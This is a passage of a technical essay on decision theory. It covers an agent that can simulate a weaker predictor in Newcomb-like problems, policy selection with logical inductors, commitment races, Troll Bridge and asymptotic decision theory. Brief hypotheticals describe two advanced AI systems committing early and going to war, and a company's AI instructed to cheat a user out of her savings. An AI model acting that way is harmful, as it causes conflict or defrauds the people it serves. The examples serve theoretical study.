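The argument also works for less accurate predictors. In another of their examples, the predictor tosses a coin and simulates the agent only on tails. On heads, it fills the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should assign probabilities in such cases, and the two main answers make p either 1/4 or 1/3. CDT recommends one-boxing with either value.

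Cooper and colleagues point out that this differs from the argument for FDT. An FDT agent supposes that its decision settles both its act and the prediction, whereas an agent that may be a simulation thinks that it controls only one of them and doesn't know which.

In Drescher's problem, the predictor is too weak to run a copy of the agent. Suppose the predictor takes T steps to reach its forecast. The agent simulates these steps one by one and then chooses, which takes more than T steps. A copy inside the predictor would have to do the same within the predictor's T steps, which is impossible. An agent that has finished simulating the predictor can therefore conclude that it is the real one. Its probability p of being a copy is then zero, and by the formula one-boxing is worth $1,000 less than two-boxing.

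A predictor could get around this by running only the last part of the agent's reasoning and giving the copy a made-up result, so that the copy wrongly believed it had carried out the simulation. The predictor in the transparent-box version does something similar when it simulates an agent that sees a full box. Even a small chance of this would matter, since a probability of 0.1% is enough. But Drescher's agent knows the predictor's program well enough to run it, and can see that the program contains only general reasoning about agents of its type.

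Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't simulate it. Perhaps an agent should treat anything that is certain to act exactly as it does as a copy of itself. Drescher's predictor would qualify, since its forecast always matches the agent's act. But the agent no longer has a reason to doubt where it is, because it remembers a long calculation that the predictor never carried out and has already worked out the forecast that it might supposedly be making. To believe that it could still change that forecast, it has to suppose that a calculation has a different result from the one it knows, as an FDT agent does.

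Their general results don't cover a strict predictor either, meaning one that fills the box only when one-boxing is certain. The results require that a small change in the agent's probability of one-boxing never causes a sudden jump in the predictor's behavior. A strict predictor's probability of filling the box jumps from 0 to 1 when the agent's probability of one-boxing rises from 0.999 to 1.

An agent that chooses a policy doesn't need to believe that it may be a copy. Soares and Fallenstein say only that such an agent acts *as if* it couldn't tell whether it was making a real observation or was part of someone's prediction. Drescher's agent could be certain that it is the real one and still one-box, as long as it chose its policy using the beliefs it had before the simulation.

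## The case for one box: decide before simulating

An agent that already knows the prediction can see a gain in one-boxing only by supposing that a finished calculation had a different result. An agent can avoid this by choosing after brief reasoning, then simulating the predictor later or not at all. It has as much computing power as Drescher's agent, but if its reasoning is short enough, the predictor can follow it and fill the large box.

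The choice has to be final. If the agent would reconsider after simulating the predictor, a competent predictor can foresee that and will leave the box empty.

### Nesov's proposal

In 2012 Vladimir Nesov suggested how a proof-based agent could do this. He argued that Drescher's agent fails because it finds the same contents in the large box whichever act it supposes, and the predictor is too weak to prevent the agent from computing its forecast. He therefore proposed that the agent avoid discovering the forecast too soon.

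He adapted the rule of playing chicken with the universe, under which an agent takes any act that it proves it will not take. The new rule is about what the agent proves about the predictor:

1. The predictor uses its limited computing power to look for a proof that the agent will one-box. It fills the large box if it finds one, and otherwise leaves it empty.
2. The agent reasons for up to M steps. If it infers during those steps that the predictor will fill the box, it two-boxes.
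3. During the same steps, the agent looks for proofs of what each act would pay. If it finds that one-boxing would pay $1,000,000, it one-boxes and stops.

If the agent and the predictor both reason soundly, the agent never carries out step 2, in which it takes both boxes after inferring within M steps that the box will be full. Suppose it did make that inference. Since its reasoning is sound, the predictor has found a proof that the agent one-boxes. Since the predictor's reasoning is also sound, the agent does one-box. But by step 2 it two-boxes, which is a contradiction.

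The agent can still prove the conditional "if I one-box, the predictor will fill the box", because proving it doesn't reveal whether the box is full. Step 3 requires only this conditional. Nesov made the same distinction for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents that read each other's code can cooperate if each can prove that its own cooperation would bring about the other's, so they would both do worse if they hid everything from each other.

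The rule doesn't guarantee that the predictor fills the box, since it is equally consistent with a predictor that finds no proof and leaves the box empty. Nesov said only that the rule might make the agent simple enough for the predictor to foresee.

### Whether the agent would find out anyway

Wei Dai did not see how the rule could work, and reported that Slepnev didn't either. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, a step-by-step record of its run is a proof that it does, with a length proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that goes through all proofs up to a high length limit will find this proof and then two-box. Dai thought the rule could prevent this only by stopping the predictor from forecasting one-boxing at all, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

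Nesov answered that the agent stops long before it reaches that record. M is very small compared with what the agent could do. The agent finds the conditional proof early and acts on it without examining the longer proofs. The aim is to keep the full box unpredictable until the agent has chosen, not to make a full box impossible.

Suppose the predictor has a million steps, the agent has a trillion, and M is ten thousand. The agent can't trace the predictor's million steps in ten thousand of its own. But the predictor can run the agent's program until it stops and still have 99% of its time left, and such a run is a proof of what the agent does. The agent can establish by a short general argument that a predictor with a million steps will see the result of any program that stops within ten thousand, so if the agent one-boxes, the box will be full. While choosing, the agent in effect has less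 computing power than the predictor, so the situation resembles LaVictoire's version of the problem, in which the agent trusts the predictor and gets $1,000,000.

Stopping early only keeps the agent from learning the prediction through the long record of the predictor's run. A short argument might also reveal the prediction, and the rule in step 2 is meant to exclude such arguments. M has to be large enough for the agent to find the conditional proof and small enough for the predictor to follow everything the agent does. Whether the agent finds the proof in time depends on its search order. Slepnev thought the idea might one day give a nice solution to Drescher's problem, but said he didn't know how to formalise it in general.

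One participant thought Slepnev's original agent might not need an extra rule. Suppose there is a short proof that one-boxing is the best act. The agent acts on it, and the predictor, which can find the same proof, fills the box, so one-boxing is best. So if "one-boxing is best" has a short proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem this implication should be enough to guarantee that the statement has a proof. The participant's sketch leaves open whether that proof would be short enough for the predictor to find.

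Another participant, gRR, wanted an agent that knows the prediction and still one-boxes. This agent finds every part of the world program that provably returns the same answer as the agent itself, replaces all of them with a single variable, and takes the act that gives the highest payoff in the altered program. If the prediction provably matches the agent's act, the same variable stands for both, so the agent calculates that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. Slepnev replied that he had tried something equivalent, in which the agent looks for a formula that gives its payoff in terms of its act. More than one formula fits, and if the agent first finds "the payoff is $1,000 whatever I do", it can two-box and thereby make that formula true. Nesov's agent avoids this problem only if it finds the useful conditional first.

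### Mennen's algorithm

In 2016 Alex Mennen described an algorithm for the problem that uses probabilities as well as proofs. A component that reasons about uncertain logical facts estimates the agent's expected payoff conditional on each possible output. The agent chooses its output early enough for the predictor to simulate that part of its reasoning. Mennen intended it as the simplest algorithm that gets the right result for good reasons, not as a general solution.

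A critic raised two cases in which the agent can't simply leave the simulation aside.

In one, the agent receives a bonus for writing down every step of the predictor's reasoning along with its choice of boxes. An agent that settles its whole output early can't include these steps, because it hasn't yet run the simulation. Mennen conceded that the algorithm would need a modification. The agent could look for ways to divide its output into pieces and decide on each piece separately, so that it chooses the boxes immediately and fills in the simulation later. It would need some rule of thumb for which divisions to consider and how much computing power to use on each.

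Mennen noticed a further difficulty with this repair. To see that the plan is good, the agent might have to prove in advance that its later simulation will be correct, and agents of this kind have trouble proving that their own later reasoning is reliable. The agent could run the simulation in a simpler subroutine that is easier to prove things about, but that would mean changing the algorithm again.

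In the other case, the agent needs the result of the simulation to carry out its choice. Suppose each box has a combination lock, and the agent can work out the combinations only by running the predictor's program. Dividing the output doesn't obviously help, since the agent can't yet tell which string of digits would open the large box alone. It could decide early to "find the combinations, then open only the large box". But it will know the prediction before it opens anything, and it has to stick to the plan anyway. An agent that can do that is following a policy chosen in advance, as UDT's defenders recommend, and no longer gains anything from not knowing the prediction. Mennen had no good answer to this case.

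The algorithm also raises the earlier worry that an agent may treat its own two-boxing as evidence against the predictor's axioms. Mennen later considered this worry more serious than it had first seemed. The algorithm seemed to behave well only if the agent did not trust itself too much, but an agent that distrusts itself does badly at tasks that take a series of decisions, because it can't rely on its later choices. Mennen would have preferred to ask what *would* happen under each act, but could not say exactly what that meant.

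### Slepnev's number game

The predictor in Drescher's problem has no payoff, but the weaker player in Slepnev's number game does. In that game, a human and a stronger player, a UDT agent, each write a number from 0 to 10, and each is paid the amount they wrote only if the sum is at most 10. The human writes 9, and the UDT agent foresees this and writes 1.

A proof-based agent reaches this answer the same way it reaches two-boxing. It simulates the human and finds the 9. It can then prove that writing 1 pays $1 and that any other number pays nothing.

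One reader objected that a truly updateless agent would do better. It would reason that if it always wrote 5, people would learn that they couldn't bully it and would stop writing 9. One of the two authors (Soares and Fallenstein) replied that we surely want a decision theory that reasons this way, but that the proof-based one doesn't. The hard part is writing down an algorithm that reasons this way.

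The reader's argument depends on whether the human responds to the agent's rule:

| Agent's rule | Best number for a human who foresees the rule | Agent's payoff against that human | Agent's payoff if the human writes 9 regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the best reply to the human's number | 9 | $1 | $1 |
| Always write 5 | 5 | $5 | $0 |
| Always write 9 | 1 | $9 | $0 |

Let q be the probability that the human foresees the rule and responds to it, and suppose the human otherwise writes 9. Always writing 5 then averages $5q, which beats a certain $1 if q is above 0.2.

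In an earlier discussion of the game, participants imagined finding a rock with the number 9 on it in place of the other player. If someone put the rock there because they expected the agent to settle for 1, the agent should refuse, since its willingness to settle is the reason it faces a rock. If the rock would have been there anyway, refusing just costs the agent a dollar. Slepnev's human falls between these two cases. The human reasons about the agent, but only from having heard that UDT agents predict well, and might write 9 against any agent with that reputation. The same uncertainty arises in Drescher's problem, where the predictor reasons about agents of a certain type but never simulates this particular agent.

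Yudkowsky has described a way of refusing that costs less, for a related game in which one player offers a split and the other accepts or rejects it. The second player accepts an unfair split just rarely enough that offering it doesn't pay. Applied to Slepnev's game, with $5 each as the fair split, the agent would answer a 9 by writing 1 with probability slightly below 5/9, and otherwise write something larger, so that neither gets anything. The human then averages slightly less than

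9 × 5/9 = $5,

and does no better than by writing 5. If the human writes 9 regardless, the agent still averages almost $0.56.

### The advantage of being predictable

The LessWrong post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) limits the numbers in Slepnev's game to 0 through 3. In practice each player chooses between 1 and 2. If both write 2, the sum is 4 and neither gets anything. Suppose the stronger player correctly foresees the weaker player's number with probability p, and otherwise expects the other number. The stronger player writes 1 when it expects a 2, and 2 when it expects a 1. The weaker player gets $1 for certain by writing 1 and an average of $2p by writing 2. It therefore does better on average by writing 2 whenever p is above one half, so it can exploit foresight that is far from perfect.

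Commenters pointed out that this is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. A driver who is certain that the other will go straight does best to swerve. So if you play against God and have firmly decided not to swerve, God foresees this and has to swerve. A car with a rock on its accelerator would do just as well as you against any intelligent driver.

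The commenters disagreed about why the rock wins. One credited its stupidity. Another said that a rock has no preferences, so it has nothing to lose and can't really win. A third said the human succeeds by being predictable, because the other side can see that certain options are closed. The economist Thomas Schelling had shown that a player often gains by visibly giving up options, because the other player may have been acting on the possibility that they would be used. Someone who writes down a 9, shows it to the other player and leaves the room gets the same result without any simulation.

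This explanation fits Slepnev's game better than stupidity does. The human gains because the agent can be sure of the 9 and has no fixed response that the human can see.

### A contest to think less

If the less capable player wins, capable players might try to become less capable. Dai raised this worry about timeless decision theory in 2009, asking why it should lead to "stupid winners". Yudkowsky replied that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always use less. Dai doubted that this was possible in practice. If the agent decides to think less, opponents who reason in the same way may decide the same. They may also distrust the agent, because they can't simulate it to check whether it is really thinking less. A player known to have little computing power gets the advantage of moving first without having to do anything.

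Yudkowsky thought computing power was irrelevant because the core of a decision like this needs very little of it. The players are contending over whose choice depends on whose, and an agent doesn't have to let its choice depend on every move an opponent makes. It should ignore threats, because giving in gives others a reason to make them, and respond to offers that it wants others to make. It refuses an opponent that has resolved to destroy both sides unless it is paid a ransom, but accepts a trade that benefits both. On this view, writing 9 is a threat, and the agent should be the kind of agent that doesn't respond by writing 1.

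This helps against an opponent who is still deciding what to do and takes the agent's policy into account. Against one who has already committed, refusal leaves both with nothing. Both sides can also adopt firm policies that clash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. They make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to threats they believe. In general, the one that commits first can control what the other does, so each has a reason to commit as soon as possible, before thinking much about what to commit to.

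An agent moves second here if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. An agent that simulates its opponent therefore moves second, even if it could have acted years before the opponent did. This explains why simulation hurts the agent in Slepnev's game, and why deciding before simulating would help.

But an agent that decides early knows less when it decides. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve, after a little thought about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. They picked slightly different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain, so each later sees the other's fair demand as bullying, and they go to war. Yudkowsky's way of discouraging unfair offers likewise assumes that both sides know what a fair split is. The pressure to be first pushes even capable agents to commit before they are wise enough to foresee such conflicts and choose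 better commitments. Each gains by committing a little sooner than the others, even though they would all gain if everyone learned more before committing.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposed that each side should not simulate the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew the claim that this makes it easy to resist the other side's influence. He still thought the proposal might keep a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster. One difficulty, described in a related discussion, is that if players can gain by turning themselves into rocks before anyone looks, others have a reason to suspect every rock and punish whoever might have made it.

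Nesov's early decision is safer in Drescher's problem than in these games. The predictor isn't trying to gain anything from the agent, so it has no commitment that could clash with the agent's. One-boxing also benefits the agent if the predictor foresees it.

### When it pays to be able to simulate

Being able to simulate the other player isn't always a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can work out the other's move always wins. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied the general question in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), using a model in which one player can give up an amount c of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, and then play the best reply. The other player can't tell whether this has happened.

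In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting a company's AI manage it. If the company has told the AI to cooperate, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it has told the AI to cheat, Alice loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Alice can also walk away, in which case neither gains anything. Without simulation, the company would cheat with high probability, so Alice walks away.

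Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI. There is then an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own, where both do better:

- The company cheats 7% of the time. At that rate, trusting blindly costs Alice 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 on average compared with knowing what the AI will do, exactly the price of the simulation.
- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Cheating then earns the company 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.

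Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away still exists, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of games in which lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. In these games, if simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any equilibrium without simulation.

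In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, having the option to simulate never hurts the player who has it. The result can be very different when the interests of the two players partly overlap. In the following game, the row player can simulate the column player, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

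Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left. The row player knows this, so they choose Down and get 2. If the row player is sure to simulate, the column player can choose Right and rely on the row player to see it and reply with Up. This raises the column player's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the row player's from 2 to 1. With free simulation, both results are possible in equilibrium. If the row player receives a small subsidy for simulating, only the result that is worse for them remains. The same subsidy in Chicken removes the equilibrium that favours the simulating player, much as the agent's foresight does in Slepnev's number game.

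The ability to simulate can also hurt both sides. Suppose two partners could start a profitable business, with one of them protecting the money with a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password, that partner would steal the money, so the first refuses to start the business.

Drescher's problem fits this model if the predictor gets a small reward for a correct forecast. The agent is then the player who can simulate. Kovařík and colleagues measure the value of a simulation by how much better the agent can reply once it knows the other player's move. Two-boxing is the best reply to either prediction, so the simulation is worth nothing. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the predictor simulates the agent. The agent is then in the position of the company in the savings example, and benefits because the other side can check what it will do.

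The model excludes the early decision Nesov proposed, because it assumes that a player who simulates always chooses the best response to what it finds. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits their results. The results would not cover an agent that could simulate the predictor and still stick to one-boxing.

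## How early the policy has to be chosen

To get the million, Drescher's agent has to choose its policy using beliefs that don't yet include the prediction. This is hard for a proof-based agent, because it has no beliefs about a statement until it finds a proof. Researchers around MIRI therefore turned to logical inductors, which assign probabilities even to statements that nobody has proved or refuted. An agent with a logical inductor has a series of earlier belief states, and it has to pick which one to use when choosing its policy.

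### A market in mathematical statements

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016. A logical inductor works like a market in which every mathematical statement has its own share, which pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the inductor sets a price for the shares, and that price is its probability for the statement. For example, a price of 10 cents for a share in "the billionth digit of pi is 7" means a probability of 10%. P_n stands for all the prices on day n, also called stage n.

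A theorem prover publishes more proved statements each day. The traders are computer programs that look at the prices and place orders. The inductor has to set its prices so that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

This requirement forces the inductor to learn patterns. For example, the statements "the first decimal digit of 1/3 is 3", "the second decimal digit of 1/3 is 3" and so on are all true. If the inductor kept pricing them at 60 cents, a trader could buy one share of each, gain 40 cents every time, and make unlimited profits, so the prices must approach $1. The digits of pi have no known pattern, so if a digit is too distant for any trader to calculate in time, the price of each possible value stays near 10 cents.

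A logical inductor's guarantee applies only in the long run and doesn't determine the price on any particular day. A trader that starts with most of the money can hold prices at unreasonable levels until it has lost enough of that money. The known algorithm for building an inductor also eventually simulates every possible trader, which makes it far too slow to use, so logical inductors serve only as a mathematical model of limited reasoning.

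### The problem restated

LaVictoire's model gave one party stronger axioms and the other more computing power. Demski points out that this distinction disappears with logical inductors, because an inductor with enough computing power learns to trust the stronger axioms. The two parties then differ only in how long they compute. The agent runs its inductor to stage n, while the predictor runs one only to an earlier stage, g(n), and fills the large box according to the probability its inductor gives to one-boxing at that stage.

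Suppose n is 1,048,576 and g(n) is the square root of n, which is 1,024. By the time the agent acts, it can have repeated the predictor's whole calculation and learned the result.

The number n also labels the problem, so there is a series of problems in which computing power grows with n, as in the reply to Leong about fairness. If the agent eventually always chooses the same act, the predictor becomes reliable in the long run, but the agent cares only about the money in the current problem.

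### Why the agent two-boxes at stage n

The simplest agent of this kind runs its inductor to stage n, uses the resulting prices to calculate the expected payoff of each act, and takes the act with the higher expected payoff. By then it knows what is in the large box, so it two-boxes, as in Drescher's original argument.

Experience may not correct this, because the agent may struggle to learn that one-boxing goes with a full box even if one-boxers find the box full throughout the series. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why it is hard for such an agent to learn about acts it doesn't usually take.

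Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10. A trader with most of the market's money bets that if the agent takes the $10, the payoff will be zero. The agent believes the market and takes the $5. A conditional bet is void if its condition fails, so the trader gets its money back and can make the same bet the next day. The agent may go on taking the $5 forever because of this bet, which is the probabilistic counterpart of a spurious proof.

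The usual remedy is for the agent to explore, taking each act a small fraction of the time so that false bets about neglected acts lose money. The agent's own market must not be able to foresee when it will explore. In Drescher's problem, the predictor runs for less time than that market, so it can't foresee this either. It fills or empties the box according to what the agent usually does, so the agent finds the same contents when it explores as on other occasions, and two-boxing brings $1,000 more. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a 2018 post on a rival approach, describes how the agent then two-boxes more and more often until it gets $1,000 on every round.

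Garrabrant shows that the same thing can happen even if the predictor is as powerful as the agent. In his example, leaving out a scaling factor, the agent takes either 5 or 10 units. It also receives up to 100 more, in proportion to the probability its own inductor assigns to its taking the 5. An agent that reliably took the 5 would get about 105 units. But the agent can look up that probability before it acts, and the probability is the same whether it then explores by taking the 5 or the 10. So it learns to take the 10 almost every time and ends up with about 10 units.

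A predictor powerful enough to foresee the exploration would remove this difficulty but would still leave a second one, which Garrabrant calls the lack of updatelessness for computations. The agent knows a bit, 0 or 1, that the otherwise much stronger predictor doesn't know. Again the agent takes 5 or 10 units. If the bit is 1, it also receives up to 100 units, depending on the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the 5 *if the bit had been 0*.

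The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1, which yields 5 units in the first case and 110 in the second, or 57.5 on average. But an agent that decides after learning the bit sees no reason to take the 5. If the bit is 0, taking the 5 gets it 5 units less than taking the 10. If the bit is 1, it can no longer change what it would have done had the bit been 0. So it takes the 10 in both cases and gets 10 units each time.

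If the bit came from a coin toss, a UDT agent would choose a policy using its prior, the probabilities it held before the toss. Garrabrant's difficulty is that a logical inductor has no such prior, because its later prices don't come from conditioning one original set of probabilities on what it has learned since.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes one effort to supply the missing prior. Roughly, a universal inductor is a logical inductor that never sees any theorems, and so stays uncertain about which mathematical theory is true. But Drescher's agent needs to be uncertain about what a particular computation returns, which is a different kind of uncertainty.

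### Policy selection

In 2017 Demski proposed using an early stage of the agent's own inductor in place of a prior. His method, policy selection, works as follows:

1. Run the inductor to a stage f(n) that is much smaller than n, such as the logarithm of n.
2. List some policies. Each is a program that reads the later prices P_n and returns an act.
3. Use the prices at stage f(n) to estimate the payoff, conditional on the agent selecting each policy.
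4. Select the policy with the highest estimate. On rare occasions, explore by selecting one at random instead.
5. Run the inductor on to stage n, give its prices to the selected policy, and carry out the act that the policy returns.

In the example where n is 1,048,576, the base-2 logarithm of n is 20, so the agent selects its policy at stage 20. The predictor makes its forecast at stage 1,024, and the agent acts at stage 1,048,576. The inductor has not yet worked out the forecast at stage 20, but the predictor has plenty of time to rerun the agent's first 20 stages and compute which policy the agent selected.

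The agent could choose a policy of one-boxing whatever the later prices are. The predictor sees this and fills the box. If the agent instead chooses a policy of taking whichever act has the higher expected payoff at stage n, the predictor sees that this leads to two-boxing and leaves the box empty. If the prices at stage 20 reflect how the predictor responds to each policy, the agent selects the first one, and it still one-boxes after it works out that the box is full.

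This is the best choice in the table of four policies, with early market prices used as the probabilities. Nesov's agent also decides early, but it decides which act to take, whereas Demski's agent decides only how its later knowledge will affect the act and so can use that knowledge wherever the policy allows.

The agent now learns from exploration that one-boxing earns more. It explores by selecting a random policy at stage 20. The selection has to be unpredictable only to the market at stage 20, and the predictor at stage 1,024 can see it. The box is therefore full when the agent tries a one-boxing policy and empty when it tries a two-boxing policy.

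The method has two technical complications. At stage 20 the market doesn't yet trade in statements about a number as large as n, because they are too long. The agent therefore estimates each policy's payoff in an unspecified problem whose early stage is 20, and the policy looks up the details of the actual problem later. The list of policies also has to grow slowly as n increases. If it grew too fast, most of the estimates would be inaccurate, and the highest one would usually be an overestimate. With slow growth, traders have time to find overestimated policies at the top of the list and profit by betting against them, which lowers the estimates.

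Policy selection also avoids the impossible suppositions that trouble FDT. At stage f(n) the agent has not yet proved what the prediction is, so it can use ordinary conditional probabilities, as in EDT. Demski concludes that there is a series of accounts of what would happen under each policy, one for each amount of computing. No single account is the correct one, but some have more of the properties we want than others. A two-boxer can accept this and still insist that the agent should act on the last account in the series, since it contains the most knowledge. Policy selection shows how an agent could one-box for a reason, but it doesn't show that the agent should act on an earlier account rather than the last one.

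### A predictor with a 95% threshold

Demski considers a predictor that fills the large box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. The agent can then do slightly better than by always one-boxing if it selects a policy that one-boxes with a probability just above 95%. To randomize, the policy uses statements that even the agent's own later market can't predict.

If the agent one-boxes with probability q and the predictor estimates q correctly, the average payoffs are:

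| Probability of one-boxing | Large box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | $1,000,000 |
| 0.96 | full | $1,000,040 |
| 0.95 | full | $1,000,050 |
| 0.94 | empty | $60 |
| 0 | empty | $1,000 |

The agent gains at most $50 this way, and it loses almost the whole million if the predictor's estimate falls slightly short of 95%. Let d be the probability that this happens to an agent right at the threshold. That agent averages

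$1,000,050 − d × $1,000,000,

which is more than $1,000,000 only if d is below 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Logical inductors are accurate only in the long run, so an agent would need a good deal of experience with the predictor before going so close to the edge.

Demski also considers a predictor that puts in an amount of money proportional to its confidence. The agent does best by always one-boxing, as it does with the similar predictor that Kosoy mentioned.

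### Too early or too late

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it works only if someone has chosen f well. If the agent selects its policy too late, the market has already computed the prediction. In the example, if f(n) were also 1,024 or more, the box's contents would appear to be the same under every policy, and the agent would select one that two-boxes.

No single choice of f is early enough for every predictor. If the predictor stopped at the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is about 4 in the example, stage 20 would be too late.

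If the agent selects a policy too early, the one that looks best may be terrible, and the agent will follow it anyway. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to make them coherent. A slowly growing f also delays improvement. If the market needs 1,000 stages before its judgement of policies is sensible, and f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent won't select sensible policies until n reaches 2^1000, a number with 302 digits.

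The same choice arises in counterfactual mugging when a calculation replaces the coin toss. The agent pays if the result is too hard to calculate by stage f(n). For it to pay when the calculation is easier as well, f has to be slower. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays in those cases has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

Sometimes the critical fact is available to the agent from the start. Demski imagines a creator who wants an agent that plants flowers, but gives it other goals and runs it only if the creator can tell from its code that it will plant them. The agent finds planting costly, but would rather plant flowers than never exist. If it doesn't yet know at stage f(n) whether it exists, it chooses the policy of planting. But it seems natural to give an agent facts about itself as axioms, and from those it might infer at once that it exists. It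 would then see no reason to plant anything, and the creator, foreseeing this, would never run it.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like Drescher's at the beginning and decide what to do as soon as it recognised one. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs aren't good enough for the agent to recognise them.

Richard Ngo suggested adding another level. The agent would first run its inductor to stage f(f(n)) and use those beliefs to decide how the beliefs at stage f(n) should determine the policy. In the example, the agent would make this first choice at about stage 4. Demski replied that it would be better in principle to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore when it chooses its policy. An agent that ignores too much may hand control to beings we don't think exist, while ignoring too little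 may cause it to miss chances to cooperate.

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the subject, agreed that extra levels can help in particular cases. But each one moves the first decision to an even earlier stage, where silly choices are more likely, and one still has to decide how fast f should grow. Soto thinks the general problem is unsolvable. Choosing the right stage requires already knowing which information the agent should use, and finding that out requires the thinking that the agent was supposed to postpone.

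I find Soto's objection convincing when applied to a general rule for all problems, but less damaging for Drescher's problem alone. There, any stage works if the market has become sensible by then and the predictor can still follow the choice, and there may be many such stages between 20 and 1,024. But someone who picks one of them already knows about the predictor, whereas an agent that has to find one by itself must rely on the same early beliefs whose quality is in doubt.

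The agent is also stuck with a policy it chooses early. That policy may include considering what other policies would do and copying the better ones, but nothing guarantees this. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without undermining its earlier choice, but doubts that policy selection will lead to one.

### Troll Bridge

Changing f doesn't help with every problem. In Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In Demski's version for policy selection, crossing because of exploration counts as a bad reason. Staying put pays 5, crossing safely pays 10, and crossing while exploring pays 0. The agent should simply cross whenever it isn't exploring. Demski sketches an argument, due mainly to Sam Eisenstat, that it will eventually refuse:

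1. Suppose that by stage f(n) there is a proof that crossing pays 0.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. Since its market accepts the proof and staying put pays 5, it can only be crossing because it is exploring.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing pays 0.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing pays 0, then crossing does pay 0. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

Once the inductor finds this proof, the agent stops crossing except to explore. *Troll Bridge*, Demski's later and fuller account, describes how odd this looks, since the agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting its reward each time, then find the proof and never willingly cross again. A slower f only delays this, because the early stage keeps growing with n and will eventually reach the proof.

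Paul Christiano doubted the argument in the comments on the 2017 post and suggested examining the case where a trader with 90% of the initial money strongly favoured crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose everything as soon as the theorem prover published the proof, at least in versions where the price of a proved statement jumps to $1. He agreed, though, that someone should check this more thoroughly.

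The argument affects Drescher's problem only indirectly. It concerns how the agent judges an act that it would take only by exploring, and exploration protects policy selection from bets like the one against the $10. An agent that gave up exploring to pass Troll Bridge would be vulnerable to those bets again.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal, gets the right result in Drescher's problem without exploration. The agent has a list of models of its situation, called embedders. It can plug any strategy into an embedder to predict what that strategy would earn. The agent first discards the embedders that give the wrong payoff when it plugs itself in. It then picks the remaining embedder whose best strategy has the highest predicted payoff, and follows that strategy.

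In Drescher's problem, the correct embedder plugs the strategy into both the agent's choice and the predictor's reasoning. "Always one-box" then earns $1,000,000 and "always two-box" earns $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* (2017) attributes this success to the agent's assumption that if it copies another agent's strategy, it will get what that agent gets. An agent that looked only at the present box would see that two-boxing pays more.

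The same post argued that this assumption leads to crashes in Chicken. Suppose the agent uses an embedder in which the other driver always learns and responds to whatever strategy the agent plugs in. "Go straight" then looks best, because the other driver would swerve. If the other driver is the same kind of agent, it reasons the same way, so both go straight and crash.

The 2018 post retracts that argument. After enough crashes, the embedder's prediction that the other driver will swerve no longer fits what happens, so the agent discards it and learns to swerve. But the post gives a different case in which two copies of the agent still seem to play Chicken badly. They have two embedders:

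- In the "copy" embedder, both drivers follow the strategy that the agent plugs in. The best strategy is to swerve some of the time.
- In the "opponent" embedder, the agent plugs in only its own strategy, and the other driver acts as the agent actually does. If the agent often swerves, the best strategy is to go straight.

If the agent reliably used the "copy" embedder, it would often swerve, and the "opponent" embedder would have the higher expected payoff. If it reliably used the "opponent" embedder, it would come to expect the other driver to go straight and would go straight less often itself, until the "copy" embedder had the higher expected payoff. So it switches between the two unpredictably. It goes straight whenever it uses the "opponent" embedder, and sometimes crashes into its copy. The post presents this as the only stable outcome with only moderate confidence, and does not show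 that both embedders meet its own condition for a fair problem.

Optimism also fails if the list of embedders is infinite. Suppose pressing a button gives an electric shock, and for every number k there is an embedder in which the shocks stop after k presses and rewards follow. However many shocks the agent has had, there is still an embedder in which the rewards are about to start, so it keeps pressing.

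Demski presents policy selection as a way to get Drescher's problem right "without getting game theory horribly wrong". His method doesn't need a list of embedders because it uses the early market instead, which hasn't yet learned enough to treat the contents of the box as independent of the policy.

### Soto's general objection

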